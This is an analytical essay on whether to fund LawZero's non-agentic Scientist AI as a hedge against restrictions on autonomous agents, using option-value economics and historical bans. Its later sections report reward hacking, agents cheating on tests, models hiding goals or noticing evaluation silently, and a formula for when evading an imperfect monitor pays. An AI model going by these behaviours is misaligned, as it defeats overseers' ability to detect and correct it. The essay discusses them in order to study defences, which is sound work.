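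Some of the work on Scientist AI suits AI, which could write the software that separates claims from facts, run thousands of small experiments, and help with the mathematics. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions that AI recently helped to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. Other tasks don't suit AI, such as deciding whether a theorem about a "dangerous Predictor" captures the danger people care about. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that such judgements, not technical execution, are the main bottleneck in alignment research, and expects this to last at least 18 months.

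That forecast may prove too cautious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April. But people can often check a research decision by running the experiment. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because people can check it only by thinking about it. A safety argument written largely by AI would need especially careful checking, since its purpose is to show that people can trust an AI.

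Research also takes only about two of the new model's four years. The rest goes to evaluation, approval and integration. If better AI halved only the research time, the total would fall to about three years.

### Would a restriction remove the AI researchers?

A funder who waits for a restriction plans to rely on AI to do research just when governments are limiting autonomous AI. How serious this problem is depends on how researchers use AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that most of the speedup at Anthropic comes from AI used as a research assistant, with people in control. Much of that help might remain available under a rule requiring approval for each important step.

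Work that waits until restrictions arrive may have to be done without AI agents. From March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46%. Agents that work alone for that long are autonomous, so a broad restriction would probably cover them unless the law exempted research. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep leading coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's staff. The answers suggest that losing agents would hurt their research, though METR (2026) warned in a May review of an Anthropic risk report that it is difficult to get calibrated answers from surveys like this.

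A restriction would slow research that AI was expected to speed up, and METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much. If research runs at twice its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, then without AI it would run at 1.2 times the old speed, and work that takes three years today would take five. If half of AI's contribution survived as supervised assistance, the same work would take three years and nine months.

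Even without restrictions on autonomous agents, outside organizations may not have access to the best AI models for doing research. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased, so LawZero cannot use them, and a government can withdraw released models, as happened in June.

These facts weaken the case for waiting until a restriction arrives, but not the case for waiting until AI is better at research. Engineering-heavy work would ideally be done shortly before a restriction, when agents were very capable and still legal, but nobody knows when that will be. A funder can allow for this uncertainty by buying more engineering as agents improve, whether or not governments seem likely to act.

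### Unfinished ideas and nearly finished ones

In the April 2025 discussion that Abram Demski opened, LessWrong contributor Vladimir Nesov similarly argued that once AIs are good enough at research, people can hand them an unfinished research agenda. Nesov develops the argument more fully in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, writing that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could help a future AI choose what to work on. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about which directions matter.

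This argument supports starting research early, but it also makes leaving it unfinished seem less harmful. A funder might pay for the theory of Scientist AI, stop there, and expect AI to build the system later.

Demski replied that an alternative that is almost ready and has support from part of the AI safety community is very different from a set of ideas that an AI could elaborate. He thought Nesov's argument suited ordinary long-term research better than work meant to change what developers do during a critical period. Nesov answered that AI help could greatly change how ready an idea was. He added that a human-developed idea would still be far from a working replacement for the largest models, so on a two-year timetable its supporters would need AI help anyway.

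Nesov is probably right about a world in which agents stay legal. Demski's distinction matters more if agents are restricted, because the AI researchers who were supposed to finish the agenda might be unavailable, and because a hospital that has just lost its agent cannot replace it with a theory.

One commenter on Nesov's longer post argued that laboratories would put their AI researchers to work only on agendas their leaders respected. Another replied that outsiders could run an agenda themselves on publicly available models, but others doubted that public access to the best models would last. One critic thought that long-term research lost perhaps nine-tenths of its usefulness if powerful AI was only a few years away, and that money for theory might do more good if spent on monitoring or policy.

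### What waiting teaches

A funder who waits may learn something before spending the money, and the break-even leaves out this benefit. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), for decisions about land. Suppose a landowner can build a permanent dam in a valley now or decide next year. The dam is worth 60. The intact valley is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing, and the owner will know which by next year. An owner who decides now by comparing averages builds the dam, because 60 is more than 50. An owner who waits keeps the valley if it is worth 100 and builds the dam if it is worth nothing, which brings 80 on average.

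Option value = E[max(dam, valley)] − max(E[dam], E[valley]) = 80 − 60 = 20

Here E means the average over the possible outcomes. Economists later applied similar reasoning to companies. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm's chance to invest to a financial option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset later. Investing uses up that right. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that their model is formally equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's, and that postponement has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's measure, which captures the value of learning once the owner has chosen to preserve, from Dixit and Pindyck's, which captures the net value of preserving. A funder needs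 the net value, because waiting for information also means losing years of use.

A funder who waits two years may have a clearer idea of whether governments are more likely to limit autonomy or capability. But waiting will not show whether Scientist AI works, because somebody has to build and test prototypes to find that out.

Dixit and Pindyck's *The Options Approach to Capital Investment* (1995) illustrates the difference with a drug company that can spend $15 million on research before deciding whether to build a factory. The factory will cost $40 million, $80 million or $120 million, with equal probability, and bring in $90 million. The research reveals the factory's cost, so the company can abandon the project if the cost is $120 million. The expected profit before research costs is then the average of $50 million, $10 million and zero, or $20 million, which is more than the research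 costs. Without the option to abandon the project, the expected profit would be $10 million, which is less than the research costs.

Small prototypes of Scientist AI are like the $15 million of research, and a training run costing billions of dollars is like the factory. Uncertainty is a reason to build the prototypes sooner and delay the training run.

The value of waiting also depends on what it will cost to expand later. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) finds that the option to wait is worth less the faster the cost of adding capacity rises, but notes that technological progress could make later investment cheaper instead. Both effects apply to Scientist AI. Better AI may reduce the human work needed, while a sudden restriction could make everyone compete for the same specialists.

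Ord's essay divides early and late work in a similar way. Specific research done now may address the wrong problem because people can't see far ahead, or somebody may later do it more easily with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that such research had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. Efforts to find a better direction, improve an organization or attract more people are more valuable when made early, perhaps by a factor of ten. Ord makes an exception for early specialist research that shows which direction to take or makes a field credible enough to attract other people.

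Ord was writing in 2014, when the median expert in a survey gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. A funder concerned with the next ten years can see the problem more clearly, so the penalty for starting early should be smaller. Some penalty remains, because a predictor built for hospitals would be of little use if governments restricted only military agents. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that deep uncertainty about when AI will transform the world should shape the whole portfolio of work. For non-agentic AI, that means preparing for an early restriction without spending the whole budget on it.

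### Three ways to fund the work

A funder can pay for all the work now, pay for a small standing team that expands when agreed triggers occur, or spend nothing until a trigger occurs. Suppose the standing team costs 30 units, and finishing its work if a restriction arrived would cost another 120. Because the team would already have done the theory and built small prototypes, people would lose one year of use instead of three.

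| Plan | Paid now | Paid if a restriction comes | Expected cost at p = 0.1 | Years of use lost under a restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full funding now | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Standing team with triggers | 30 | 120 | 42 | 1 |
| Nothing until a trigger | 0 | 300 | 30 | 3 |

If a year of use is worth 233 units, full funding and waiting each cost 100 units, including the lost use, while the standing team costs 65. The standing team is the best of the three plans whenever a year of use is worth between 60 and 580 units, so it would suit many funders who disagree about how useful a predictor would be.

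The result depends mostly on the time the team saves. If people lost two years of use instead of one, the range would shrink to between 120 and 290 units. If the team saved no time, starting early would be worse than waiting at any value. The team should therefore work on whatever takes longest, even if something else costs more. It could build and test small Predictors, collect forecasting questions whose answers will become known, and find out what evidence a hospital regulator would accept.

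Triggers need to be specific enough that the funder cannot argue later about whether they have been met. One trigger might be a government order that suspends leading models from two or more companies for over 30 days. Another might be the start of formal talks between the United States and China on binding limits. A technical trigger could also work, such as a small Predictor beating an ordinary model of the same size on unpublished questions.

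An earlier trigger saves more time but causes more false alarms. Suppose a trigger has a 30% chance of firing, and a restriction follows a year later in a third of those cases. Expanding every time it fires raises the plan's expected cost from 42 to 66 units but recovers the lost year, which is worthwhile if a year of use is worth more than 240 units. This assumes that a warning always comes a year ahead, and the June suspension gives little reason to expect so much notice. The funder should also commit the money and reserve the computing in advance, since a seven-month negotiation after the trigger fires would use up most of the warning period.

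The fourth premise, that waiting loses little, depends on whether others are already doing the work. LawZero has staff and government backing, so a standing team exists whatever the next funder does. Without such a team, a funder who waited would lose the years in the table, and perhaps some influence on policy if governments restrict a technology more readily once a substitute exists, as they may have done with ozone-destroying CFCs. With LawZero in place, the next funder can wait to fund a full-scale training run without losing much, and should spend now only on slow work that LawZero would otherwise leave undone.

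## Whether having an alternative makes restrictions more likely

The analysis so far assumes a fixed probability of restriction, but work on non-agentic AI could change that probability. Legislators might ban agents more readily if hospitals and companies had a good predictor to use instead, or less readily if a good guardrail made agents seem safe. Past bans on other products suggest that an alternative rarely brings about a restriction by itself, but can make one come sooner and go further once something else has created pressure for it.

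### The formula with a changing probability

Write x for the amount of preparation, p(x) for the probability of a restriction, R(x) for the value of the restricted world and N(x) for the value of the unrestricted world. R and N measure how well everything goes in each world, not just what the research adds. Then:

V(x) = p(x)R(x) + (1 − p(x))N(x)

A little more preparation changes this value by:

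V′(x) = p(x)R′(x) + (1 − p(x))N′(x) + p′(x)(R(x) − N(x))

A prime means the change per unit of preparation. The first two terms are the benefits of the research in each world, weighted by probability, as in the earlier calculations. The last term is the extra effect, the change in the probability of a restriction multiplied by how much better the restricted world is than the unrestricted one.

This effect is positive if preparation makes the better outcome more likely, whether that is a restriction or no restriction, and negative if it makes that outcome less likely.

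People disagree about whether restricting agents would make the world better. Someone who expects unrestricted agents to escape human control will think a restriction could prevent a catastrophe, while someone who expects agents to cure diseases, or rivals to ignore the rules, will think it could do great harm.

A tiny change in the probability of restrictions can matter because R − N is the difference in value between whole worlds. In the earlier example, broad restrictions contributed about 1.6 units to the hedging value. Raising their probability by 0.16 percentage points would add another 1.6 units if the restricted world were 1,000 units better, and would cancel the original 1.6 if it were 1,000 units worse.

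A good predictor can also make the restricted world better than the unrestricted one. Suppose a broad restriction would leave the world 20 units worse off if people had only the fallback. If the research adds 23 units with the restriction and 1 unit without it, the restricted world ends up 2 units better.

### Why limits might become more likely

Giving up agents is a smaller loss if there is an alternative. For this reason, Abram Demski thought AI laboratories would heed warning signs more readily if they had a safer technology to switch to.

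Suppose a company would lose $10 billion by withdrawing its agents, and $50 billion if it kept them and a warning about them proved right. It should withdraw them if the warning has more than a 20% chance of being right. If it could keep $4 billion of its sales by offering customers a predictor instead, withdrawal would cost only $6 billion, and the threshold would fall to 12%. The same reasoning applies to a government considering a ban. But if Ryan Greenblatt is right that safer designs will struggle to compete, the company would keep few of those sales, and the threshold would stay close to 20%.

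An alternative also lets legislators answer the objection that society cannot do without agents. A legislator who proposes to ban them from drug research has to explain what hospitals would use instead, and a predictor that has already performed well in trials is a stronger answer than a slower chat model.

Finally, companies that sell the alternative may lobby for restrictions on agents, because a ban would bring them customers. LawZero is a nonprofit and has less to gain, but companies that built its method into their products could still lobby for restrictions.

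### Why limits might become less likely

LawZero's guardrail could make restrictions on agents less likely, because it is meant for models that companies already run, as Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) points out. A government that trusted the guardrail might require it instead of banning agents. It might also lift a ban sooner, as the US government did in June once it was satisfied with Anthropic's changes. For either to happen, the government only has to believe the guardrail works well, even if it doesn't.

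The promise of a solution can also make restrictions seem less urgent. In an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) recalls once telling himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find fixes in time. Legislators might assume the same about LawZero. Politicians who want to delay restrictions could also cite Bengio's own optimism. According to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, he told Fortune in 2026 that his technical work had made him much more confident in humanity's future.

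Bengio's optimism has not weakened his support for restrictions. CBS News reports that he wants companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. But unlike Bengio, a politician who reads only the headline may not know how much work remains.

### CFCs: which came first, the substitutes or the treaty?

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the late 1990s.

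Dialogue Earth argues that technology made this political action possible. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. On this account, DuPont supported regulation because it had a substitute to sell.

However, DuPont had early research on CFC alternatives for years without supporting broad limits on CFCs. Grist (2011) reports that in 1979 the company said the alternatives would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and that any of them would need ten years of research. The threat of comprehensive US regulation receded around 1980, and DuPont and the other producers stopped researching alternatives within a year.

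Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain why in *There's Money in the Air*: new scientific reports put the likely ozone loss at 2–4%, far below earlier estimates, the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation, and customers would not pay more for substitutes while CFCs remained legal.

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the threat of regulation. In September 1986, DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFC emissions. The company said that neither the market nor regulation had given businesses enough reason to commercialize most of the alternatives. With the right incentives, it expected to supply them in volume in about five years, once toxicity tests were done and new factories were built.

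Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this admission greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. US regulators and environmental groups began to push for a complete phase-out within a decade. DuPont also had a commercial motive. Its CFC business earned little, and it expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but only government action could create a market at that price. Maxwell and Briscoe describe such alliances between environmentalists and companies as coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

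In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2021) tested whether most of the innovation came before or after the treaty. She counted US patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 CFC substitutes, and compared them with counts for chemicals with similar uses but no connection to ozone. Counts for the substitutes were low and flat before 1987. Afterwards, patents rose by 400% and articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%.

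Patents rose gradually over several years after the treaty was signed. Dugoua argues that they would have jumped immediately if companies had finished their inventions earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable. Consumer pressure is also unlikely to explain the rise, because patents rose about as much for substitutes that were not used in consumer appliances.

Dugoua's evidence suggests that regulation produced most of the development work. But the early research also mattered, because DuPont could not have given a credible five-year estimate without it. Dugoua interprets the first treaty as a modest but binding step that led companies to innovate, which lowered the expected cost of further cuts and made it easier for governments to agree on a complete ban in the early 1990s.

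If AI policy followed the same course, even an unfinished predictor could affect it. A convincing estimate of when the predictor would be ready and what it would cost might be enough, provided something had already alarmed governments. Without that alarm, the same estimate might have no effect, as DuPont's research had none in the early 1980s.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A substitute chemical cools a refrigerator as a CFC does, but a predictor cannot order compounds or book a laboratory as an agent can. CFCs were a small part of a refrigerator's price, so users could afford the change. Companies that sell agents would lose much more from a ban than DuPont did from the ban on CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that the ozone treaty could be a model for climate policy because the costs of averting climate change would be concentrated. The costs of restricting agents would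 also be concentrated.

Alternatives can be restricted too, as some CFC substitutes were. They also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did, and Congress limited them in 1990. DuPont had argued that even the possibility of such limits would discourage investment. Companies may likewise hesitate to spend billions of dollars on a predictor if the next law might restrict predictors as well as agents.

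### Cosmetics: a ban that waited for alternatives, then stopped waiting

In 1993, before alternatives to animal testing were ready, European Union legislators passed a ban on selling cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals, to take effect in 1998. The law required the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a delay if scientists had made too little progress on other ways to test safety.

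| Year of decision | Start of the sales ban | State of the alternative tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | January 1998 | None validated |
| 1997 | June 2000 | None validated |
| 2000 | June 2002 | Three validated |
| 2003 | March 2009 for most tests, March 2013 for the most complex | Progress on some tests, no candidates for the most complex |
| 2013 | March 2013 deadline kept | Full replacement of the most complex tests still impossible |

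The missing tests directly caused the first two delays. The European Commission's *Commission Directive 97/18/EC* (1997) moved the date to 2000 on the grounds that scientists had not yet validated any alternative. Its *Commission Directive 2000/41/EC* (2000) moved the date to 2002 on the grounds that they had validated only three.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/15/EC* (2003) set a maximum of six years for most tests. It allowed ten years for three complex kinds, including tests of the effects of repeated use, because there were "no alternatives yet under consideration". The state of the science still influenced the length of each deadline, but the ban no longer depended on scientists having alternatives ready in time.

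They did not meet the last one. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Animal Testing Provisions in Regulation (EC) 1223/2009* (2013) estimated that most of the remaining tests would take at least ten more years to replace. The cosmetics industry and authorities in seven countries, including France and Germany, favoured another extension.

The European Commission let the ban take effect anyway. It argued in *On the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) that Parliament and the national governments had made a political choice, and that another delay could weaken efforts to develop alternatives. It considered the earlier deadlines a major reason for the progress so far. Public money had also helped. The Commission had made about €238 million available for research on alternatives between 2007 and 2011.

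The lack of alternative tests therefore helped delay the ban by 11 years for most animal tests and by 15 for the most complex, but did not prevent it. World trade rules were another obstacle. *Animal Testing and Marketing Bans of the EU Cosmetics Legislation* (2015) cites documents from 2000 and 2002 in which the Commission objected to a sales ban because it might break those rules.

The EU could act without alternatives to animal tests partly because the ban left companies other options. They could keep using ingredients tested on animals before the deadline. About 90% of cosmetic ingredients also have other uses, and the Commission accepted data from animal tests that other laws required. Those laws could still require tests for ingredients used only in cosmetics. Personal Care Insights' *Beauty hurts* (2023) reports that an EU court upheld an order for animal tests on two sunscreen ingredients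 under chemical safety law.

A law on agents could include a clause like the one from 1993. For example, Congress might ban autonomous agents from choosing drugs to test, but only once regulators had approved a non-agentic predictor to replace them. Progress on the predictor would then determine when the ban began, so developing one in advance would greatly affect the probability of a restriction. Companies that sold agents would have a reason to argue that the predictor was not ready.

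The comparison with the EU's ban on animal-tested cosmetics also has limits. The ban was meant to protect animals, and its main drawback was a smaller choice of new ingredients. Losing agents could be a much greater loss, so governments might insist on having an alternative first, although a government frightened by a disaster might not wait for one. Rivalry between countries also matters more for AI, because restricting agents could give other countries a military advantage, which the cosmetics ban did not.

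### What people in AI policy have said

There is little direct evidence that non-agentic AI has made anyone more willing to restrict agents. When Canada and Germany announced their funding for LawZero, Canadian AI minister Evan Solomon said the funding would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help ensure that companies build AI safely. In the statement quoted by BetaKit, he did not mention reducing the downsides of limiting agents.

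Bengio comes closer to the argument in the same article, where he calls for "alternative models people can genuinely trust". *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) recommends both non-agentic guardrails and regulation, but supporting both is different from claiming that one makes the other easier to adopt. BetaKit describes Scientist AI as a babysitter for other AIs, which suggests that agents would stay in use.

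Better evidence that having an alternative makes restrictions more likely would be a bill whose sponsors say hospitals or banks would use non-agentic AI in place of agents, or an official estimate of a ban's cost that counts predictors as a substitute. Evidence against it would be a government citing a guardrail as its reason for rejecting or ending a ban.

### How large the effect might be

The four steps from crisis to broad restriction give a rough idea of how much an alternative could change the likelihood of restrictions. The steps were estimated earlier at 60%, 50%, 25% and 50%, which multiply to 3.75%. An alternative should mainly affect the last two steps, the breadth and duration of the government's response.

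If a reliable predictor raised the third step to 30% and the fourth to 55%, the result would be 4.95%, an increase of 1.2 percentage points. A convincing guardrail might instead lower those steps to 20% and 45%, for a result of 2.7%. These changes are guesses, but they show that LawZero's two products could change the result in opposite directions, and might largely cancel out if both succeeded.

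If the research has a one-in-four chance of producing a reliable predictor before the crisis, the expected increase is 0.3 percentage points. This would outweigh the 1.6 units of hedging value if the restricted and unrestricted worlds differed in value by more than about 530 units. People who expect catastrophe or enormous benefits from agents may well think the difference is that large.

A funder who wants a hedge against restrictions can therefore still have a reason not to pay for one. Someone who campaigns against limits on agents might prefer to fund the guardrail, because a successful predictor could strengthen the case for those limits. Someone who wants agents restricted has an extra reason to fund the predictor, and has reason to worry that a guardrail might make a restriction seem unnecessary.

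## What the research is worth if agents are never restricted

Even if governments never restrict agents, non-agentic research could produce guardrails for them, training methods that reduce cheating, and trustworthy help with science and forecasting. It could also persuade leading laboratories to change their designs. These benefits are probably modest, because companies and start-ups are working on most of the same problems and have produced more results.

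The more the research is worth without restrictions, the less a funder loses by wrongly forecasting them. If restrictions turned out to be impossible, the research in the earlier two-world example would be worth 1 unit instead of the expected 2.8. The version with a larger everyday benefit, and therefore a lower hedge share, would be worth 5 units instead of the expected 6.

### Guardrails for working agents

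Suppose the hospital laboratory keeps its autonomous agent, and the agent proposes to send patient records to a contract laboratory. A guardrail would block the transfer if sending the records raised the chance of a privacy breach too much. It could also reject dangerous requests before they reach the agent, as Bengio suggested in his ICLR talk. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Scientist AI will first be used to guard other systems and that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

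Customers have a reason to want such a product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to adopting agents. But a guardrail is only worth using if it is accurate. If one in 10,000 proposed actions is harmful, a guardrail that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions will stop about 100 of them for every harmful one it could catch.

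Bengio holds that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This follows because the guardrail has to foresee the consequences of an action, and a more capable agent may propose something whose harm a weaker system cannot recognize. A junior engineer can similarly approve a design with a flaw that only an expert would notice. According to TRT World, Bengio also warned that AI systems are getting better at hiding their true goals.

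This requirement is expensive to meet. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A guardrail that LawZero adapted from an open model would therefore start out less capable than the newest agents. LawZero would have to adapt a better open model every few months and accept the lag, or find billions of dollars to train its own.

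Running the guardrail costs money too. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, and a thorough check uses as much computing as four steps because the guardrail compares acting with not acting and weighs several explanations. Checking every step would multiply the computing bill by five. Checking only the five steps that spend money or send something outside the company would add 10%, but would miss harm done in the other 195.

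### How other monitors compare

Companies already use AI to read the reasoning that agents write down as they work. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The system was not running at the time. OpenAI made this estimate after the breach and about its own product, but the estimate suggests that an existing, fairly cheap method could have prevented the most serious incident of the year.

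However, written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases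 in which the model had recognized that it was being tested but had not said so.

Lindsey's update, published on December 3, reports that tools of this kind now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though Anthropic's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. They are still further along than LawZero's guardrail, which nobody outside the organization can use. Some also need far less computation. A probe, for example, is a tiny model that detects one concept, such as cheating, from numbers the agent already computes.

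Unlike these monitors, a guardrail that forecasts harm would not need access to the agent's internal activity, so a hospital or regulator could run one without the developer's help. It could also catch honest mistakes. If an agent misreads a dose without realizing it, a monitor that looks for deception will find none, but a good forecast of the patient's reaction would still reveal the danger.

The guardrail adds more if it makes different mistakes from the monitors already in use. Suppose those monitors catch 90 of every 100 harmful actions, and the guardrail would catch 60 on its own. If its mistakes are unrelated to theirs, it will catch 6 of the 10 they miss. If it tends to miss the same actions, it might catch only 1. A funder should ask LawZero to test its guardrail on cases that existing monitors have missed.

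### Training that makes cheating pay less

Reward hacking, or cheating to earn a reward, follows from how companies train agents. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that training by trial and error makes whatever earned a reward more likely to happen again. He told CBS News that this is like paying drivers to arrive sooner and relying on speed detectors to keep them within the limit, so that they learn to slow down only near the detectors.

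Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive. An agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training then favours breaking the rule whenever

P(success if it cheats) × reward − P(caught) × penalty > P(success if honest) × reward

Suppose success earns 1 point, being caught cheating loses 2 points, and the agent succeeds 40% of the time when it is honest and 90% when it cheats. If the monitor catches 20% of cheating, cheating earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points on average, more than the 0.4 for honesty. If the monitor catches 30%, cheating earns only 0.3. But Baum argues that further training can also make the agent better at avoiding detection, so the monitor has to keep improving.

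LawZero wants to remove the incentive instead, by never rewarding its Predictor for the effects of its answers and by putting any goals in the program around it. This is an appealing answer to Baum's problem because more training should make such a system more accurate rather than better at cheating. LawZero has not yet shown that agents built this way can do useful work as well as agents trained with rewards.

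The interpretability start-up Goodfire has tested a competing method. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, keep the usual reward but subtract a penalty when a probe detects an unwanted concept, such as cheating, in a model's internal activity. Booth describes one experiment in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, in which models solved maths puzzles with access to an answer file they had been told not to open. After ordinary training, they opened it almost every time. Fel and colleagues found that their method could suppress reward hacking without hurting honest performance.

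These results have two main limits. Booth reports that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Training against a probe can also make the probe less accurate, so a model may appear more honest than it is. In most of the settings Fel and colleagues tried, however, a newly fitted probe could still detect the concept.

Sometimes a clearer instruction is enough to stop agents from cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. When the researchers added a sentence stating which should take priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent reported the conflict. This works only for conflicts that somebody has foreseen. Baum notes that the model in the Hugging Face incident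 acted against safety instructions it appeared to understand.

Companies have their own reasons to reduce cheating, since an agent that fakes its results is a worse product. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misalignment throughout training and using them to help decide whether to continue or change the training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. LawZero's research is therefore worth only what it adds to this work, which could be a lot if rewards themselves cause the cheating, or little if probes and better instructions can fix it.

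### Help with science and forecasting

Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's suggestion that Scientist AI could speed up scientific progress. Bengio and colleagues expect an honest predictor to be very useful for forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work, but they have not tested one on these tasks. Such a predictor would face strong competition from AI systems trained in the usual way, which already help to settle old mathematical problems. A proof that passes a computer check is valid even if the system that wrote it is untrustworthy.

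A predictor is more likely to be useful where checking an answer is slow or expensive. Suppose the hospital laboratory's agent recommends ten drugs and gives each a 30% chance of success. In fact, five have a 30% chance and five have only a 10% chance. Each trial costs $1 million, and each success is worth $5 million. Testing all ten costs $10 million and produces two successes on average, so the laboratory breaks even. If a predictor could identify the five weaker drugs, the laboratory would spend $5 million testing the others and earn $7.5 million on average, for an average profit of $2.5 million.

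A cheaper alternative is to correct the agent's estimates using its record. If drugs it gives a 30% chance of success succeed only 20% of the time, the laboratory can treat each 30% estimate as 20%. This corrects the overconfidence, but all ten drugs still have the same estimate, so the laboratory still doesn't know which to drop. The predictor is worth its $2.5 million only if it can tell good drugs from bad ones better than the agent can.

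A non-agentic predictor may not match an agent, because the agent can search the latest papers, run simulations and learn from the results, while the predictor depends on people to supply its data. A laboratory could combine the two, using the agent to gather evidence and the predictor to assess it. In that case, part of the predictor's value would depend on agents remaining legal.

### Changing what the leading laboratories build

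The largest benefit would come if LawZero's results led a major laboratory to train its models differently, since those models reach far more people than anything LawZero could release. Mathur reports that before Anthropic uses an important new algorithm in training, it already assesses the algorithm's safety and how easy it makes a model to monitor. A method that did well on both would have a chance of being adopted.

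Practices also spread between companies through recruitment. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi cautions that candidates may praise whatever they think will get them hired. LawZero could therefore influence other laboratories by convincing one, though Goodfire may convince one first, because its penalty fits into existing training and Scientist AI would replace much of it.

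Ryan Greenblatt's doubt that safer designs can compete matters most if agents are never restricted. In the April 2025 discussion on LessWrong, he argued that it would be very hard to move the industry from agents and today's generative models to something quite different and safer, because the replacement would have to be competitive enough. He thought other ways of reducing the risk were more achievable. His argument is persuasive for a complete switch, because a laboratory that abandoned its current methods would spend billions of dollars catching up with its own products while its rivals kept improving theirs.

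Some participants were more hopeful. One pointed out that armies used unstable explosives until chemists found ones that were both stable and effective, which made the safer product the better one. The same might happen with agents if customers care about reliability, but customers can see an explosion more easily than a hidden shortcut in a program. Demski noted that people know roughly what a large training run costs, so the task is to raise the money, and a strong enough safety case might make that possible.

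A better answer to Greenblatt is that partial adoption would also be valuable. A laboratory could keep its agents and add LawZero's guardrail, or train only its monitors by the new method. Suppose a complete switch would be worth 200 units and has a 1% chance of happening, which gives it an expected value of 2 units. If partial adoption would be worth only 15 units but has a 20% chance, its expected value is 3 units. A funder who agrees with Greenblatt can therefore still support the parts of LawZero's work that companies could adopt separately.

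Governments can also change which AI systems are competitive. Mathur reports that Amodei wants a law that would let regulators block the release of models with unacceptable risks. Under such a law, a slightly less capable agent might outsell its rivals if it passed its safety tests three months sooner, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. One participant in the LessWrong discussion stressed that governments would have to believe in the danger, expect the safer design to help and have it available in time.

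A rule that makes safer agents more profitable but leaves people free to use them does not count as a restriction here. The formula counts its benefits under the unrestricted world, even though they depend on politics. An investment with a low hedge share therefore does not depend on limits to agents, but it might still depend on other laws.

### How the research could do harm

Better predictors could make agents more capable, because an agent built around one would foresee the results of its actions more accurately and plan better, whether it worked for a hospital or a criminal. According to Infobae, Bengio accepts that people could misuse even a safe method and wants strong governance alongside it. This danger is small while Scientist AI lags behind the leading models, because anyone building an agent has better options, but it grows if the research succeeds.

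A good guardrail could also increase the total harm from agents by making people willing to use more of them. If it halved the harm per task but led companies to give agents three times as many tasks, total harm would rise by 50%. The benefits would triple, so the extra use could still be worthwhile if the remaining harm came from ordinary mistakes, but not if it included a small chance of catastrophe.

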